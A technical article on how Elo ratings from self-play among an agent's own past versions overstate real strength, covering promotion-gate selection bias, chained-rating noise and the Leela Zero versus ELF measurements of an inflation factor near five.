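# Elo inflation in self-play: what ratings against an agent's own past versions overstate

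## What a self-play rating measures

In self-play, a game-playing program, or agent, trains by playing against copies or earlier versions of itself and learning from the results. A version is the agent's saved state at one point in training. Developers also call it a checkpoint or, if the agent is a neural network, a net. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go this way from the rules alone. Volunteer projects such as Leela Chess Zero and KataGo, which plays Go, have since used the same method to train very strong engines.

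People who train an agent by self-play need to know whether the newest version is stronger than the older ones. They usually measure this with Elo ratings, which chess federations use for human players. A self-play rating is an Elo rating based only on games between versions of the same agent. It takes little effort to measure and normally climbs over a training run. But it tends to climb faster than the agent's results against other opponents improve, in some cases several times faster, so anyone who treats it as a measure of general playing strength will overestimate the agent.

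### The Elo formula

Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, designed his system for American tournament chess, which adopted it in 1960. Every player gets a single number. If one player's number exceeds another's by d points, the system predicts the higher-rated player's average score per game:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, so a player with an expected score of 75% might win three-quarters of its games and lose the rest, or win half and draw the rest.

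| Rating difference d | Expected score | Points won per point lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 1.0 |
| 35 | 55.0% | 1.2 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 1.8 |
| 200 | 76.0% | 3.2 |
| 400 | 90.9% | 10.0 |

Inverting the same formula gives a rating difference from a match result. A player who scores a fraction s of the match points is 400 × log10(s / (1 − s)) rating points ahead of the opponent.

*Elo Ratings for Large Tournaments of Software Agents in Asymmetric Games* (Wise, 2021) derives the Elo formula from the older Bradley–Terry statistical model, in which each player has a strength S and A beats B with probability S_A / (S_A + S_B). A player who wins 75% of the time has three times the opponent's strength. In a ladder of players who each win 75% against the one below, strengths run 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. The rating is the logarithm of the strength, scaled so that 400 points mean a factor of ten,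 so each threefold increase in strength adds about 191 points.

Adding up the rating gaps between successive versions is valid only if one number per player predicts the result of every pairing. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) calls this assumption, transitivity, the central limitation of the Elo system and gives rock-paper-scissors as a counterexample. Three players who always choose rock, paper and scissors respectively would end up with the same rating, so the formula would predict a 50% win rate for each pairing, when the true rates are 0% or 100%. Non-transitivity is milder in real games, but it still occurs. A can beat B and B can beat C, yet A may beat C by less than the ratings predict, or even lose.

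### Where zero lies

The formula uses only the rating difference d. Adding 500 points to every player's rating changes no prediction, so whoever publishes a rating has to choose a zero point.

Many self-play projects set random play at a rating of 0. LCZero's *Lc0 training* (2018), a guide for volunteers to Leela Chess Zero, does this, as does KataGo's rating graph. KataGo's author, lightvector, calls the choice arbitrary in *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*, a forum thread where one net was rated about 13,227. That figure can't be meaningfully compared with a chess grandmaster's 2,700. Jones, working with the board game Hex, instead set perfect play at 0, which was possible because an existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9.

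Another option is to borrow a scale by fixing one player, the anchor, at a known rating and measuring the others relative to it. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), which rates agents for the video game StarCraft II, gives the game's built-in "very hard" bot a rating of 1000. The AlphaZero paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), used one baseline program per game as the anchor, taking its rating from public lists and entering it in a tournament with AlphaZero's own versions. Humans can also serve as anchors, and Wise cites AlphaGo Zero's 5,185 as a rating on the human scale.

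An anchor moves the whole scale up or down but does little about the distances between the other players, which still depend on the opponent pool, the set of players whose games determine the ratings. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) held a baseline agent at 1000, and the ratings of unchanged agents still varied significantly when the other agents in the pool changed. The paper reports win rates as its main result and Elo only as a supplement.

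### Chaining and joint fit

A developer can build a self-play rating in two main ways. The simpler is a chained rating. Each new version plays a match against the one before it, and the developer uses the Elo formula to convert the score into a rating difference, then adds that to the previous version's rating. This takes only one match per version, however long training lasts. The Leela Chess Zero project drew its early public rating curve this way.

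A joint fit instead takes all recorded games at once and searches for the set of ratings that makes those results most probable. In symbols, it maximises the sum, over all games, of

s × log(E) + (1 − s) × log(1 − E)

where s is the actual result and E the expected score under the candidate ratings. The best-known program for this is BayesElo, which its author describes in *Bayesian Elo Rating*. Coulom also builds in a prior, a starting assumption that players are close together, so that a large gap takes many games to establish. After a single win BayesElo puts the winner 82 points ahead; after ten wins out of ten, 338. An older program, Elostat, reports 600 points in both cases.

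Games between distant versions make the two methods differ. If the record contains only matches between neighbours, each rating difference can match its own result exactly, so a joint fit without a prior gives the same numbers as the chain, and running BayesElo does not make up for the missing games.

### Ten versions, 704 points

Suppose version 0 of an agent has ten successors, and each scores 60% against the version before it. A 60% score corresponds to a rating gap of 400 × log10(1.5), or about 70.4 points, so ten steps add up to about 704 points. At that gap, the Elo formula predicts that version 10 will score 98% against version 0.

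The developer has measured ten results of 60%. The 98% remains an extrapolation from them until versions 10 and 0 play each other. lightvector makes this point about a gap of 1,150 points, which in theory means winning 750 games for each one lost. In practice, in KataGo's ratings or any others, such a gap means that a player wins three to one against players who win three to one against other players, and so on, about six times over.

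If the long match is then played and version 10 scores 90%, that result alone implies a gap of 382 points, well short of 704. A joint fit with the same number of games in all eleven matches gives a gap of about 461 points. It predicts 57% for each neighbouring pair and 93% for the long match, but the actual scores were 60% and 90%. No set of ratings fits all eleven results exactly, because they are not transitive. The fit spreads the error across the matches, and anyone who sees only the finished curve will not notice it, so it helps to ask for the table of match results behind it.

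*ShuttleArena* (2026), a study of self-play in simulated badminton, includes such a table, with each entry based on 200 rallies. Later versions usually beat earlier ones, but not always, and a version can do well against recent opponents while still struggling against an older style. The accompanying rating curve, a joint fit, only summarizes the table.

All of this concerns matches between versions of the agent. An outside opponent is a player that is not a version of the agent and did not train with it. Suppose one scores 50% against version 0. If the one-number assumption held perfectly, version 10 would score 98% against this opponent. But the same ten match results could also occur if each new version gained 20 points in general play and another 50 from learning to punish habits that its predecessor has and the outside opponent does not. Each version would still beat its predecessor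 60–40, and version 10 would still be rated 704 points above version 0. Against the outside opponent, however, version 10 would have gained only 200 points and would score 76%. The general gain could also be 60 points per step, or 5, and the ten results would look the same.

The worked example supports the claim that each version beats the last, and makes it likely that something has improved, but it doesn't show how large the improvement would be against an unfamiliar opponent. Go players learned this from following the program Leela Zero. In the forum thread *LZ's progression*, dfan wrote that adding up successive self-play rating differences always gives too optimistic a total. dfan was unsure whether this came from summing many small differences or from self-play results carrying over poorly to other opponents. A long match between distant versions can reveal the first problem, but detecting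 the second requires outside opponents.

### Inflation and the inflation factor

Inflation here means the excess of the gain in a self-play rating over the gain that outside opponents measure. The inflation factor puts a number on it:

inflation factor = rating gain against past versions / rating gain against outside opponents, over the same period

The invented agent above gained 704 points against its own past versions and 200 against the outside opponent, so the factor is about 3.5. A factor of 1 would mean that the self-play gain carries over in full. Because the factor compares two gains, it doesn't depend on where the rating scale puts zero. A chart that starts from random play and reaches five figures is therefore not inflated just because of its starting point.

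In human chess, rating inflation means a slow drift in what a number stands for, so that a 2700 player today might be weaker than a 2700 player of forty years ago. Around 1979, one active player was rated above 2700 on the international list, and by September 2012 there were 44. Analysts disagree about how much of that rise reflects better play. Such drift comes from the way points enter and leave a large pool as people join, improve and retire. Self-play inflation, by contrast, can appear within a single agent's record in an afternoon of training, without any change in the scale.

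Developers of self-play engines acknowledge that self-play ratings can be inflated, though their estimates of the size differ. Leela Chess Zero's FAQ, *Where do I start?*, warns that self-play tends to exaggerate gains compared with games against other engines. According to KataGo's training site, the ratings in its graph, which are based on about two million rating games, may be "mildly inflated due to only playing other KataGo nets". The site also says the games involve a variety of nets to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects.

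Uncertainty in the outside gain, the factor's denominator, also makes the inflation factor uncertain. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) rated three late versions of a chess agent against Stockfish, a leading conventional engine, with Stockfish's search limited to a known strength. From the first of these versions to the last, the agent gained 16 points when it searched 64 times per move and lost 52 when it searched 400 times. Each rating was based on 100 games, so the standard error on either change is roughly 40 points, and both changes are compatible with no progress. Dividing a self-play gain by either one would give a meaningless result. A usable inflation factor needs an outside gain much larger than its standard error, and the same search settings for both gains.

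### What self-play ratings are good for

Developers still use self-play ratings despite these faults because the method is quick and a recent version is nearly always an even match. If we ignore draws, the information that one game gives about a rating difference is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the expected score. This product is largest at 50%, and a developer would need about thirteen times as many games to get the same precision at 98%. Games against outside opponents of fixed strength therefore become less informative as the agent improves and wins more of them. *AlphaStar Unplugged* notes that an agent that wins every game against the reference players has an infinite rating, and that research can then continue only after someone adds stronger opponents.

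Leela Chess Zero's developers therefore use the self-play rating to check the health of the training run. In their 2018 guide, they call it "a crude but fast estimate" and refer readers who want to know playing strength to matches against other engines, which took more computing time and often lagged behind. The guide also reports that over about 300 networks, the self-play rating fell a long way while ratings from outside matches rose or held steady. Self-play ratings can therefore understate playing strength too, at least for a while.

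Self-play ratings are easiest to justify when no rated opponent exists. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style agent on Nim, a game in which two players take turns removing counters from one of several heaps and whoever takes the last counter wins. Nobody had a Nim program with an established rating, so each new version played all its stored predecessors instead. It started at 1000, and its rating changed after every game, as in human chess. A win earned K × (1 − expected score) points, with K at 32 for the first 20 games and 16 after that. Zhou and Riis concede that the resulting ratings are "inherently relative to the pool" of versions and cannot be compared with ratings from elsewhere, but they call the ratings a robust indicator of progressive improvement within the pool. Playing every predecessor took about 200 compute-hours for the largest game.

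In Nim, unlike chess and Go, a short calculation gives the winning moves in any position, so a self-play rating can be checked against correct play. With five heaps the rating rose quickly, and the network's preferred moves were far better than random. With six heaps it rose more slowly. With seven it levelled off after about 420 rounds of training, and the network picked winning moves hardly more often than a random player would. The rating ranked the three agents' progress correctly and reflected the stall, but it did not show how little the seven-heap network had learned about Nim. Part of this mismatch may come from the test, because Zhou and Riis scored the network's moves without search, while in rated games the agent searched ahead.

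## Checking how the number was built: promotion and chaining

The way a project picks new versions and adds up their match results can raise a self-play rating without making the agent any stronger. Kai Laskos, who tests chess engines, suspected something like this in *Something goes wrong with lc0 since yesterday?* (2018), a thread on the TalkChess forum. One Leela Chess Zero net stood 270 points above an earlier one in self-play, but did only 50 to 60 points better against conventional engines. Laskos asked whether the developers were using a promotion gate, and whether it fed the progress graph. Anyone judging a self-play rating can start with the same questions, because answering them requires no new games.

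### What a 55% gate adds

A promotion gate is a rule that accepts a new version only if it beats the current best by a set margin. AlphaGo Zero and Leela Zero, its open-source reimplementation, both required 220 wins in 400 games, or 55%. If the project then raises the rating by the difference the match score implies, every promotion adds at least 35 points, the Elo difference that corresponds to a 55% score.

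Suppose a candidate is exactly as strong as the current best. Without draws, it wins 200 of the 400 games on average, with a standard deviation of √(400 × ½ × ½) = 10. The normal approximation treats the number of wins as a bell curve. Wins come in whole numbers, so the cut-off for "220 or more" sits at 219.5:

chance of passing = P(Z ≥ (219.5 − 200) / 10) = P(Z ≥ 1.95) ≈ 2.6%

Here Z is a standard normal variable. The candidate passes about once in 39 tries, the figure that a Go player called jlt gave in reply to chut, in *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?* When it does pass, its average number of wins is

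mean + standard deviation × φ(z) / P(Z ≥ z) = 200 + 10 × 0.0596 / 0.0256 ≈ 223

where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at the cut-off. That is a score of 55.8%, and the chart goes up by 41 points for a net that is no better than the one it replaced.

Now take a candidate that really is 10 points better. It expects to score 51.4%, or 205.8 wins, and the cut-off is 1.37 standard deviations above that. It passes 8.5% of the time, with 224 wins on average, and the chart credits it with 42 points. (Leaving out the half-win correction gives 7.7% and 43 points.) The same calculation for other true leads gives this table:

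| True lead over current best | Chance of passing | Average credit after passing | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6% | 41 | 41 |
| 10 | 8.5% | 42 | 32 |
| 20 | 21% | 44 | 24 |
| 40 | 63% | 50 | 10 |
| 80 | 99.6% | 80 | 0 |

The inflation comes from selecting on a noisy measurement. Each match score reflects the true difference plus some luck, and the gate promotes a candidate only when the total is high, so the luck in the promoted candidates' scores is positive on average. This happens even when every calculation is correct, and longer training doesn't average it out, because each promotion adds more inflation. After twenty promotions of candidates that were each truly 10 points better, the chart would show a gain of about 840 points when the true gain was 200.

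The table also shows that gating is mainly a concern late in training, when most candidates are about level with the current best and the gate can account for most of the rise in rating. Early in training, when each version is far stronger than the last, a gate adds almost nothing.

In the thread where dfan warned against adding up self-play differences, a forum user called moha imagined the extreme case, in which a bug makes every net play at random and the rating graph still climbs. Vargo, who had started the thread, replied that the climb would be "probably logarithmic" and so slow as to be almost non-existent. The climb would be slow but linear, because each candidate's chance of passing never changes. A thousand candidates would yield about 26 promotions and 1,040 points.

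A 55% gate is also a weaker guarantee of improvement than it seems. If 900 of 1,000 candidates are level with the current best and the other 100 are 40 points stronger, about 23 of the level candidates and 63 of the stronger ones would pass, so more than a quarter of the promotions would bring no improvement.

For the small Go project described in *Leela Zero Score*, Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) trained a program on the 9 × 9 board to maximise its winning margin. They promoted a new net when it won at least 55% of 400 games. Their graph sets the first, random net at 0 and adds up the rating gains from the gate matches, which they say "clearly yields a positive bias". The rating rose by about 200 points per promotion between the 4th and 8th promotions, but by about 37 points per promotion over the last eight, barely more than the smallest step the gate allows. Steps this close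 to the minimum are a warning sign in any such graph, because a project with no real progress would produce them too.

The best net ended at 4,720 on that graph. Pasqualini and colleagues played it against nets from SAI, a related Go program with its own rating scale, and it scored 48% against one rated about 3,000. Their rough calibration on the SAI scale rises 1,950 points, from 1,000 to 2,950, over the same stretch where the gate-based graph rises 3,634 points, from 1,086 to 4,720. Selection probably explains only part of the excess. The stretch covers 52 promotions, so the calibrated gain averages about 37 points per promotion. Selection at the gate would inflate a true lead of that size to about 49 points, but the graph shows an average of 70. The calibration was only a first estimate for choosing opponents, and its low end is especially uncertain.

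Pasqualini and colleagues decided in advance to stop after 40 candidates in a row failed. If every candidate were only as strong as the current best, there would still be about a 65% chance that at least one of the next 40 passed. A program that had stopped improving would therefore get nearly two accidental promotions on average before the run ended, adding about 75 points to its rating.

### Noise without a gate

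Many projects now promote every new version, as AlphaZero did. That removes the selection, and a chained rating built from such matches is unbiased as long as rating differences really do add up. It is still noisy. In 400 games without draws between near-equal players, the standard error of the score is 0.5 / √400, or 2.5 percentage points, which corresponds to about 17 rating points. The errors of separate matches are independent, so they add as squares, and the error of a chain grows with the square root of the number of links:

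error after n links ≈ 17.4 × √n

After 100 links, the standard error is about 174 points, so a 95% range would extend about 340 points either way. Draws narrow the range a little because they make game scores vary less.

How much this matters depends on how fast the agent is improving. Borrmann (2018), in *Self Elo*, simulated a chart for Leela Chess Zero with 100 nets, each about 1 point stronger than the last. Each net played 450 test games, 40% of them drawn. By the end, the true gain was 100 points and the accumulated error was about 127. Roughly one in five such charts would finish below where it started. Borrmann urged the developers to remove the recent self-play curve from the project's front page because it was mostly noise and confused people.

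Another participant, MathAndreas, answered that Leela Zero's graph was much more useful because it had a gate. Trevor G disagreed, saying that a gated graph accumulates the same noise, "except the graph is guaranteed to go up", and the arithmetic supports this. An ungated curve that wanders at least looks unreliable, but a gate removes that warning by hiding every downward step.

### Shawul's nets and the random player

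In 2019, Daniel Shawul, who wrote the chess engine Scorpio, ran into the noise problem, which he described on TalkChess in *best way to determine elos of a group*. His training run produced a new net every 512 games, far more often than Leela Chess Zero's. He matched each net only against the one before it, with 200 games per match, and fitted the ratings with his own version of BayesElo. After 40,000 training games, his net was rated below net 0, which played at random, even though it was at least 100 points stronger in a direct match.

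Another user thought the graph was mathematically impossible. Shawul attributed it to variance, and the numbers support that explanation. Shawul's rating table, which another participant, Michel, quoted in a reply, has net 0 at −111 and net 80 at −238, so the chain was wrong by at least 227 points. With 200 games per link, nearly half of them drawn, the error is about 18 points per link and about 160 over 80 links, so an error of 227 is unremarkable. The table showed margins of only about ±38 for most nets, because the BayesElo option used to compute them treats the opponents' ratings as exact. Those margins measure the uncertainty in a net's distance from its neighbours, but a reader would naturally take them for the uncertainty in its distance from net 0.

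Michel had already explained in reply to Shawul's first post that if each version plays only the previous one and there is no gate, the Elo estimate is unbiased, but its variance keeps growing until it is worthless as an absolute rating.

A week later Shawul added a gate, so that only nets that equaled or beat their predecessor generated training games. The new run gained 900 points in 18,000 games. Michel then warned of bias: if all nets are equally strong and only those scoring above 50% pass, half will pass, and the chart will show steady progress where there is none. In 200-game matches without draws, each net that passed would gain about 20 points on average. Laskos guessed that a run of 1,000 nets might show 6,000 to 7,000 points of progress, of which 3,000, give or take 1,500, would be inflation from the gate.

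Shawul had a fair defence. His gate decided only which nets produced training games. His plot included the nets that failed the gate as well as those that passed, and he rated nets against a few reference versions chosen by their number in the sequence, not by their results. Michel's last reply gave the general rule that inflation arises when the structure of the tournament depends on its results rather than being fixed beforehand. A chain laid down in advance has large errors but no bias. Making every new game a match against the strongest player so far, judged by results, keeps the large errors and adds bias.

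### The same argument at Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero's developers had faced the same issue a year earlier. In March 2018 the project dropped its 55% gate and began accepting any net that lost by no more than 50 Elo points. Linscott (2018), in *Promoting up to -50 ELO matches now*, called it "basically 'always-promote'" with a safeguard against large regressions. Volunteers objected when nets that looked weaker were accepted, and one asked why the project didn't accept only positive results. Michel Van den Bergh replied that if the nets were equally strong, half of them would pass such a test.

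A few days later, net 92 was rated 4,564 on the graph, 130 points below net 83. Some volunteers saw this as a regression, but the developers had also played the two nets directly, and net 92 came out 20 points ahead. The 150-point gap between the chained ratings and the direct match is hard to explain by ordinary noise, because only five links joined the two nets and, with about 600 games per match, the combined error should be around 35 points.

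Van den Bergh gave two reasons why the graph was wrong. The project used the same matches for gating and for measuring progress, which creates bias. More seriously, each match had only a few openings, and the preferred openings changed as training went on. Each link therefore measured strength in different openings, so there was no reason for the rating differences to add up. Linscott confirmed that the match games usually followed a single opening.

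Repeated openings also undermine the gate calculation, which assumes 400 independent games. If every game effectively occurred four times, the 55% gate would rest on only 100 independent games, and an equally strong candidate would pass about 18% of the time instead of 2.6%. Van den Bergh advised using an opening book, a prepared set of varied starting positions, for the rating matches. The direct match between nets 83 and 92 may have been inconclusive too. When another volunteer used a book to compare net 94 with net 83, the newer net was about 40 points behind after 64 games, with an error of roughly 40 points.

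### Remedies and their costs

After the gate match decides whether to promote a candidate, a second match of fresh games can supply its rating. A candidate truly 10 points better then gets 10 points on average. The second match takes 400 games and is played only for promoted candidates, so when one candidate in twelve passes, it adds only about 8% to the games spent on gating.

The developer has to record the second result whatever it is. If a poor score can cancel the promotion, the second match becomes part of the gate and its score is also subject to selection. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* describes a two-match gate in which a candidate must score at least 48% against the current best net twice in a row. This gate is suitable for keeping out bad nets. An earlier rule based on training loss, a measure of how well the net fits its training data, had promoted a net about 270 points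 weaker than the one it replaced. But the scores from the two gate matches shouldn't go into a rating. Fresh games also don't reduce accumulated noise.

**A direct match between distant versions** avoids chaining results through the versions in between. In May 2018 Vargo listed eleven successive Leela Zero promotions, most of them won with close to 55% of the games, and multiplied the odds together. This predicted that the newest net would score 93.24% against the oldest, a gap of about 456 Elo points. Vargo then played 100 games between them, and the newest won 78–22, which implies a gap of about 220 points.

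Vargo wondered whether 100 games were too few. The error is about 42 points for the 100 games and about 55 for the chain, so the shortfall of 236 points is more than three times the combined error. Selection explains the shortfall much better than sampling error does. If the true gain was 220 points over eleven promotions, each promotion gained an average of 20, and the gate table gives an average credit of 44 for a gain of that size. The chain's average credit was 41, so the gate alone could account for the whole discrepancy, although gains that don't add up across promotions would produce the same result.

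Chaining can also understate a gain, as dfan showed with a toy game in which the higher random number wins. Alice draws from 1 to 100, Bob from 51 to 150 and Carol from 101 to 200. Bob beats Alice about 87% of the time, and Carol beats Bob equally often. Chaining those results predicts that Carol will beat Alice 98% of the time, but Carol always wins.

A match between distant versions also exposes cycles. Uberdude, another participant, described three versions that beat each other in a cycle because each is good at something different. If training selected them in order, the chained rating would rise with every cycle even though the agent got no stronger. A match between a version and its counterpart from one cycle earlier would show the lack of improvement.

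A direct match between distant versions is still fairly precise if the gap is not too wide. At a 90% score, 400 games measure the difference with an error of about 29 points, compared with 174 for a chain of 100 links. At 98% the error is about 62, and beyond that the match provides very little information. Shawul found that net 0 scored 3.8% against net 600 and 5.5% against net 800, so the later net looked weaker. When the two later nets played each other, net 800 beat net 600 by about 159 points. Net 0's few wins were flukes in games that ended within about five moves.

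Fitting all games jointly helps only when the record includes matches between non-adjacent versions in the chain. In a gated project, each rejected candidate has usually played a single match, against the current best net. That result doesn't measure how far the best net is above its own predecessor, so including the rejected candidates' matches doesn't correct for lucky promotions. Michel pointed out that the models behind BayesElo and Ordo, a similar program, don't account for opponents being chosen by their results.

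Laskos worked out a set of cross-matches that requires relatively few extra games, using a few reference versions spread over the run. Every ordinary version plays 200 games against the latest reference version, and each reference version plays 800 against the one before. In a trial with 25 versions after version 0, the plain chain took 5,000 games and gave the last version's rating a margin of error of ±238 points, at about 95% confidence. The reference scheme took 8,000 games and reduced the margin to ±52. Laskos expected the scheme to need only about 10% more games than the plain chain in runs of several hundred versions. For runs that improve quickly at first, Laskos placed the reference versions at 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, so that no match was too one-sided.

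In *SAI*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) believed that gating and playing only against predecessors inflate ratings, so they rated about 1,000 networks together using some 13,000 pairings, where a chain would have needed about 1,000. Their second training run still had a weak gate, since it exported ten networks per generation and promoted whichever did best against the previous one. This selection also inflates ratings. If ten equally strong networks each played 400 games, the winner would look about 27 points better than it was.

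A project can keep its gate without adding up the margins into a rating. The training system for the Go program QZero, described in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026), keeps a pool of past networks and continually updates the newest network's win rate against each of them, which takes less computation than calculating Elo ratings. MathAndreas proposed something similar for Leela Chess Zero, where every new net would play a fixed reference net until the gap between them grew too large and the reference was replaced.

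This takes few or no extra games, but the project gives up its single rising curve. Comparisons between neighbouring versions also become less precise, because measuring two versions through a third player gives four times the variance of a direct match for the same total number of games. *ShuttleArena* puts the error in each win rate at about ±7 percentage points, or nearly 50 rating points, for 200 rallies between near-equal versions.

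### Weaknesses that every version shares

Even after all of these remedies, a rating can still overstate the agent's strength against other opponents. These remedies remove luck and errors from adding rating differences when comparing versions, but every game in the record is still between versions of the same agent.

Suppose all versions misjudge a certain kind of position, and none has learned to steer the game into it or to punish the mistake. The weakness then never decides a game between them. It lowers each version's rating against an outside opponent by, say, 300 points but leaves the rating differences between versions unchanged. Fresh games, distant matches and a joint fit all rely on those differences, so none of them can detect the weakness. The seven-heap Nim agent that Zhou and Riis trained could be rated against all its predecessors, and its network still chose winning moves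 hardly more often than chance.

Bill Spight, a Go player who once ran a rating system, thought Leela Zero had a problem like this when it played ELF, a separately trained Go program. In Spight's view, successive versions of Leela Zero had improved at the skills they shared but kept weaknesses that ELF could exploit.

Fresh games and cross-matches also don't correct for skills that work only against related versions. If version 0 in the earlier ten-version example has all the habits that its successors learned to exploit, version 10 will score about 98% against it in fresh games, however many cross-matches are added. The 704 points would then accurately measure the gap between the two versions, but not the gain against an outside opponent.

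## Measuring the excess with one fixed outside opponent: Leela Zero and ELF

The simplest way to find skills that work only against related agents is to keep playing one outside opponent whose strength never changes. Leela Zero got such an opponent, ELF, in May 2018, and the forum member Uberdude used it to estimate an inflation factor of about 5.

### Two reproductions of AlphaGo Zero

Leela Zero ran on volunteers' computers, which played games in the background and uploaded the results to the project's server. By early May 2018 the project had collected about 7 million games. Its public graph set random play at zero and added up the Elo gains from the gate matches, which put the best network at about 10,700.

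Facebook's AI researchers also set out to reproduce AlphaGo Zero with ELF OpenGo, but trained it on 2,000 of their own graphics processors. Facebook (2018) released the program with a record of 198–2 against Leela Zero, then the strongest publicly available Go program. An earlier version of the announcement gave the score as 200–0, but Leela Zero had played with too little thinking time, so Facebook reran the games. ELF won a longer match 980–18. It also won all its games against four top professionals, 20 in total according to Facebook (2019).

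*ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) calls this first network the prototype and says that nobody can reproduce it, because the team changed the code during training. The network can still serve as a fixed opponent, since that only requires it to stay the same. PyTorch's *Releases* download page lists it as v0, and anyone could play against the same file months later.

A volunteer converted ELF's network to run in Leela Zero's program. Uberdude reported in *Facebook release Zero bot, open source code/weights* that the first conversion was faulty, ELF lost badly and the project cancelled the match. A corrected version then beat Leela Zero's best network 402–29, according to 361points' *Facebook ELF Influence On LeelaZero Opening Patterns*. The project repeated the match every few weeks as its own networks improved.

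### The same network gains 882 points

On Leela Zero's graph, ELF's rating after each match was the current Leela Zero network's self-play rating plus the rating difference implied by the score. In August, Vargo noticed that ELF v0's rating had climbed from 11,198 to 12,080 and asked whether "ELF v0 is really so much stronger than ELF v0".

Uberdude replied in chut's thread with a list of the matches and added two more rows later that month. The gaps below are calculated from the win rates with the Elo formula, using the exact game score for the first row.

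| Date, 2018 | Leela Zero network | Its self-play rating | ELF v0's win rate | Gap implied by win rate | ELF's rating on the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | 130.5 | 10,730 | 93% | 457 | 11,198 |
| 5 May | 136 | 10,959 | 94% | 478 | 11,444 |
| 20 May | 141 | 11,185 | 90% | 382 | 11,560 |
| 27 June | 151 or 152 | 11,566 or 11,609 | missing | – | 11,886 |
| 29 July | 157 | 11,806 | 72.5% | 168 | 11,974 |
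| 30 July | 159 | 11,844 | 79.5% | 235 | 12,080 |
| 16 August | 166 | 12,065 | 74.0% | 182 | 12,247 |
| 25 August | 172 | 12,236 | 69.7% | 145 | 12,382 |

"130.5" is Uberdude's label for the network that ELF beat 402–29. The date in the second row is probably a few days early, because another forum member reported a 94.2% result against a network that the project did not promote until 9 May.

From 4 May to 30 July, Leela Zero's self-play rating rose 1,114 points. ELF's rating rose 882 points over the same period, although ELF was the same file throughout. Leela Zero can only have closed the difference:

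real gain = 1,114 − 882 = 232 points

inflation factor = 1,114 / 232 ≈ 4.8

Uberdude rounded this to 5 and suggested calling the project's unit the "Leelo".

The graph was wrong because it used the chained rating and let ELF's rating change, even though ELF itself stayed the same. If ELF's rating had been held at 11,198, network 159 would have been rated about 10,963 instead of 11,844, and network 172 about 11,053.

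Taking the graph at face value would also have led to bad forecasts. On 10 May, Vargo thought Leela Zero's regular networks could overtake ELF in three or four weeks if progress continued at a similar rate. But in late August, ELF v0 was still winning about 70% of the games. Uberdude allowed for the inflation and estimated that Leela Zero would need to reach about 13,000 on its own graph to match it.

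### How the factor depends on the endpoints

Recomputing the real gain from the win rates gives 221 points instead of 232, because the graph's first gap was 11 points wider than 402–29 implies. That moves the factor from 4.8 to 5.0. The choice of first and last network matters far more:

| First match | Ending at network 157 | Ending at network 159 | Ending at network 172 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 130.5 | 1,076 / 288 = 3.7 | 1,114 / 221 = 5.0 | 1,506 / 312 = 4.8 |
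| Network 136 | 847 / 310 = 2.7 | 885 / 243 = 3.6 | 1,277 / 333 = 3.8 |
| Network 141 | 621 / 213 = 2.9 | 659 / 146 = 4.5 | 1,051 / 237 = 4.4 |

So the factor is roughly 3 to 4 if the series stops at network 157, and 4 to 5 if it stops a day later at network 159. Between the two, the project switched from networks with 15 blocks of layers to networks with 20, which had more room to improve but started out no stronger.

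Uberdude went through the details in July, in the thread where dfan had warned about chained ratings. Network 158, the first with 20 blocks, scored 45% against network 157, and network 159 scored 50% against 157. The graph put 159 ahead of 157 by 38 points because it subtracted 31 points between 157 and 158, then added 69 between 158 and 159. The networks' results against ELF suggest that 159 was 67 points weaker than 157, with an error of about 29 points if each match had 400 games.

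Network 157 is the better endpoint for judging how much a long run of ordinary promotions inflates a rating, because all the networks up to that point had the same design. But someone reading the graph on 30 July would have seen the figure for 159 and overestimated the gain by a factor of about 5. Developers should say which versions a published factor compares, and preferably give two or three factors.

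The excess can't be measured reliably over short stretches. From network 157 to 172, the self-play rating rose 430 points and the gap to ELF shrank by 24, so the self-play gain was 18 times as large. But the error on those 24 points is about 27.

### How much of the excess the gate could explain

The 27 promotions of networks 131 to 157 added 1,076 points on the graph, or about 40 each. Against ELF, the real gain was 288 points, or about 11 each. By the earlier calculation for a 55% gate, a candidate that is truly 10 points better is rated 42 points better, on average, when it passes. Over 27 promotions, that adds up to about 1,130 points, slightly more than the graph showed.

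So lucky match scores could explain the entire 788-point excess, almost regardless of how evenly the real gains were spread. If about a quarter of the promotions each brought a real gain of 40 points and the rest brought none, luck in passing the gate would still inflate the rating by about 33 points per promotion, a total of nearly 900.

This supports moha's view that luck accumulated in test matches was the main source of Leela Zero's inflation. The shared weaknesses that Bill Spight suspected may also have contributed, but little inflation is left to explain after accounting for the gate.

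A direct match with fresh games would help separate the two explanations. If luck explains everything, network 157 should beat network 130.5 about 84% of the time, as a 288-point gap predicts. If the networks really had gained 1,076 points against each other, it should win 99.8% of games. Uberdude proposed a smaller version of this test, network 157 against network 147. The graph implied a 91% score, but Uberdude expected much less.

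A similar match from August 2019 fits the luck explanation. Later in the thread where dfan had posted, iopq reported that network 240 beat network 230 by 233–167, a gap of 58 points, give or take 18. Ten promotions that each cleared a 55% gate would have added at least 350 points to a chained rating. Most of the excess therefore appears even when both players are Leela Zero networks.

The gate can't fully explain the inflation in every project, however. Facebook trained its later ELF network without one, and Tian and colleagues still describe its self-play rating as "inflated". They built the rating twice, comparing networks 25,000 training steps apart and then 50,000 steps apart. If rating differences were additive, the two curves would agree apart from noise, but the 25,000-step curve, which has more links, came out higher. It also missed a period in which the network got worse. They found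 that decline by applying Nash averaging to a full round of matches, which rates each network on its results against a weighted mixture of all the others.

### Match sizes and playing conditions

The 4 May match had 431 games, and at a score of 93% its error is about 33 rating points. Uberdude's list doesn't give the number of games for the July matches. If they had about 400 each, like the project's ordinary test matches, the real gains and factors have these ranges:

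| Series from network 130.5 | Real gain and its standard error | Factor, 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| To network 157 | 288 ± 39 | 3.0 to 5.1 |
| To network 159 | 221 ± 40 | 3.7 to 7.8 |

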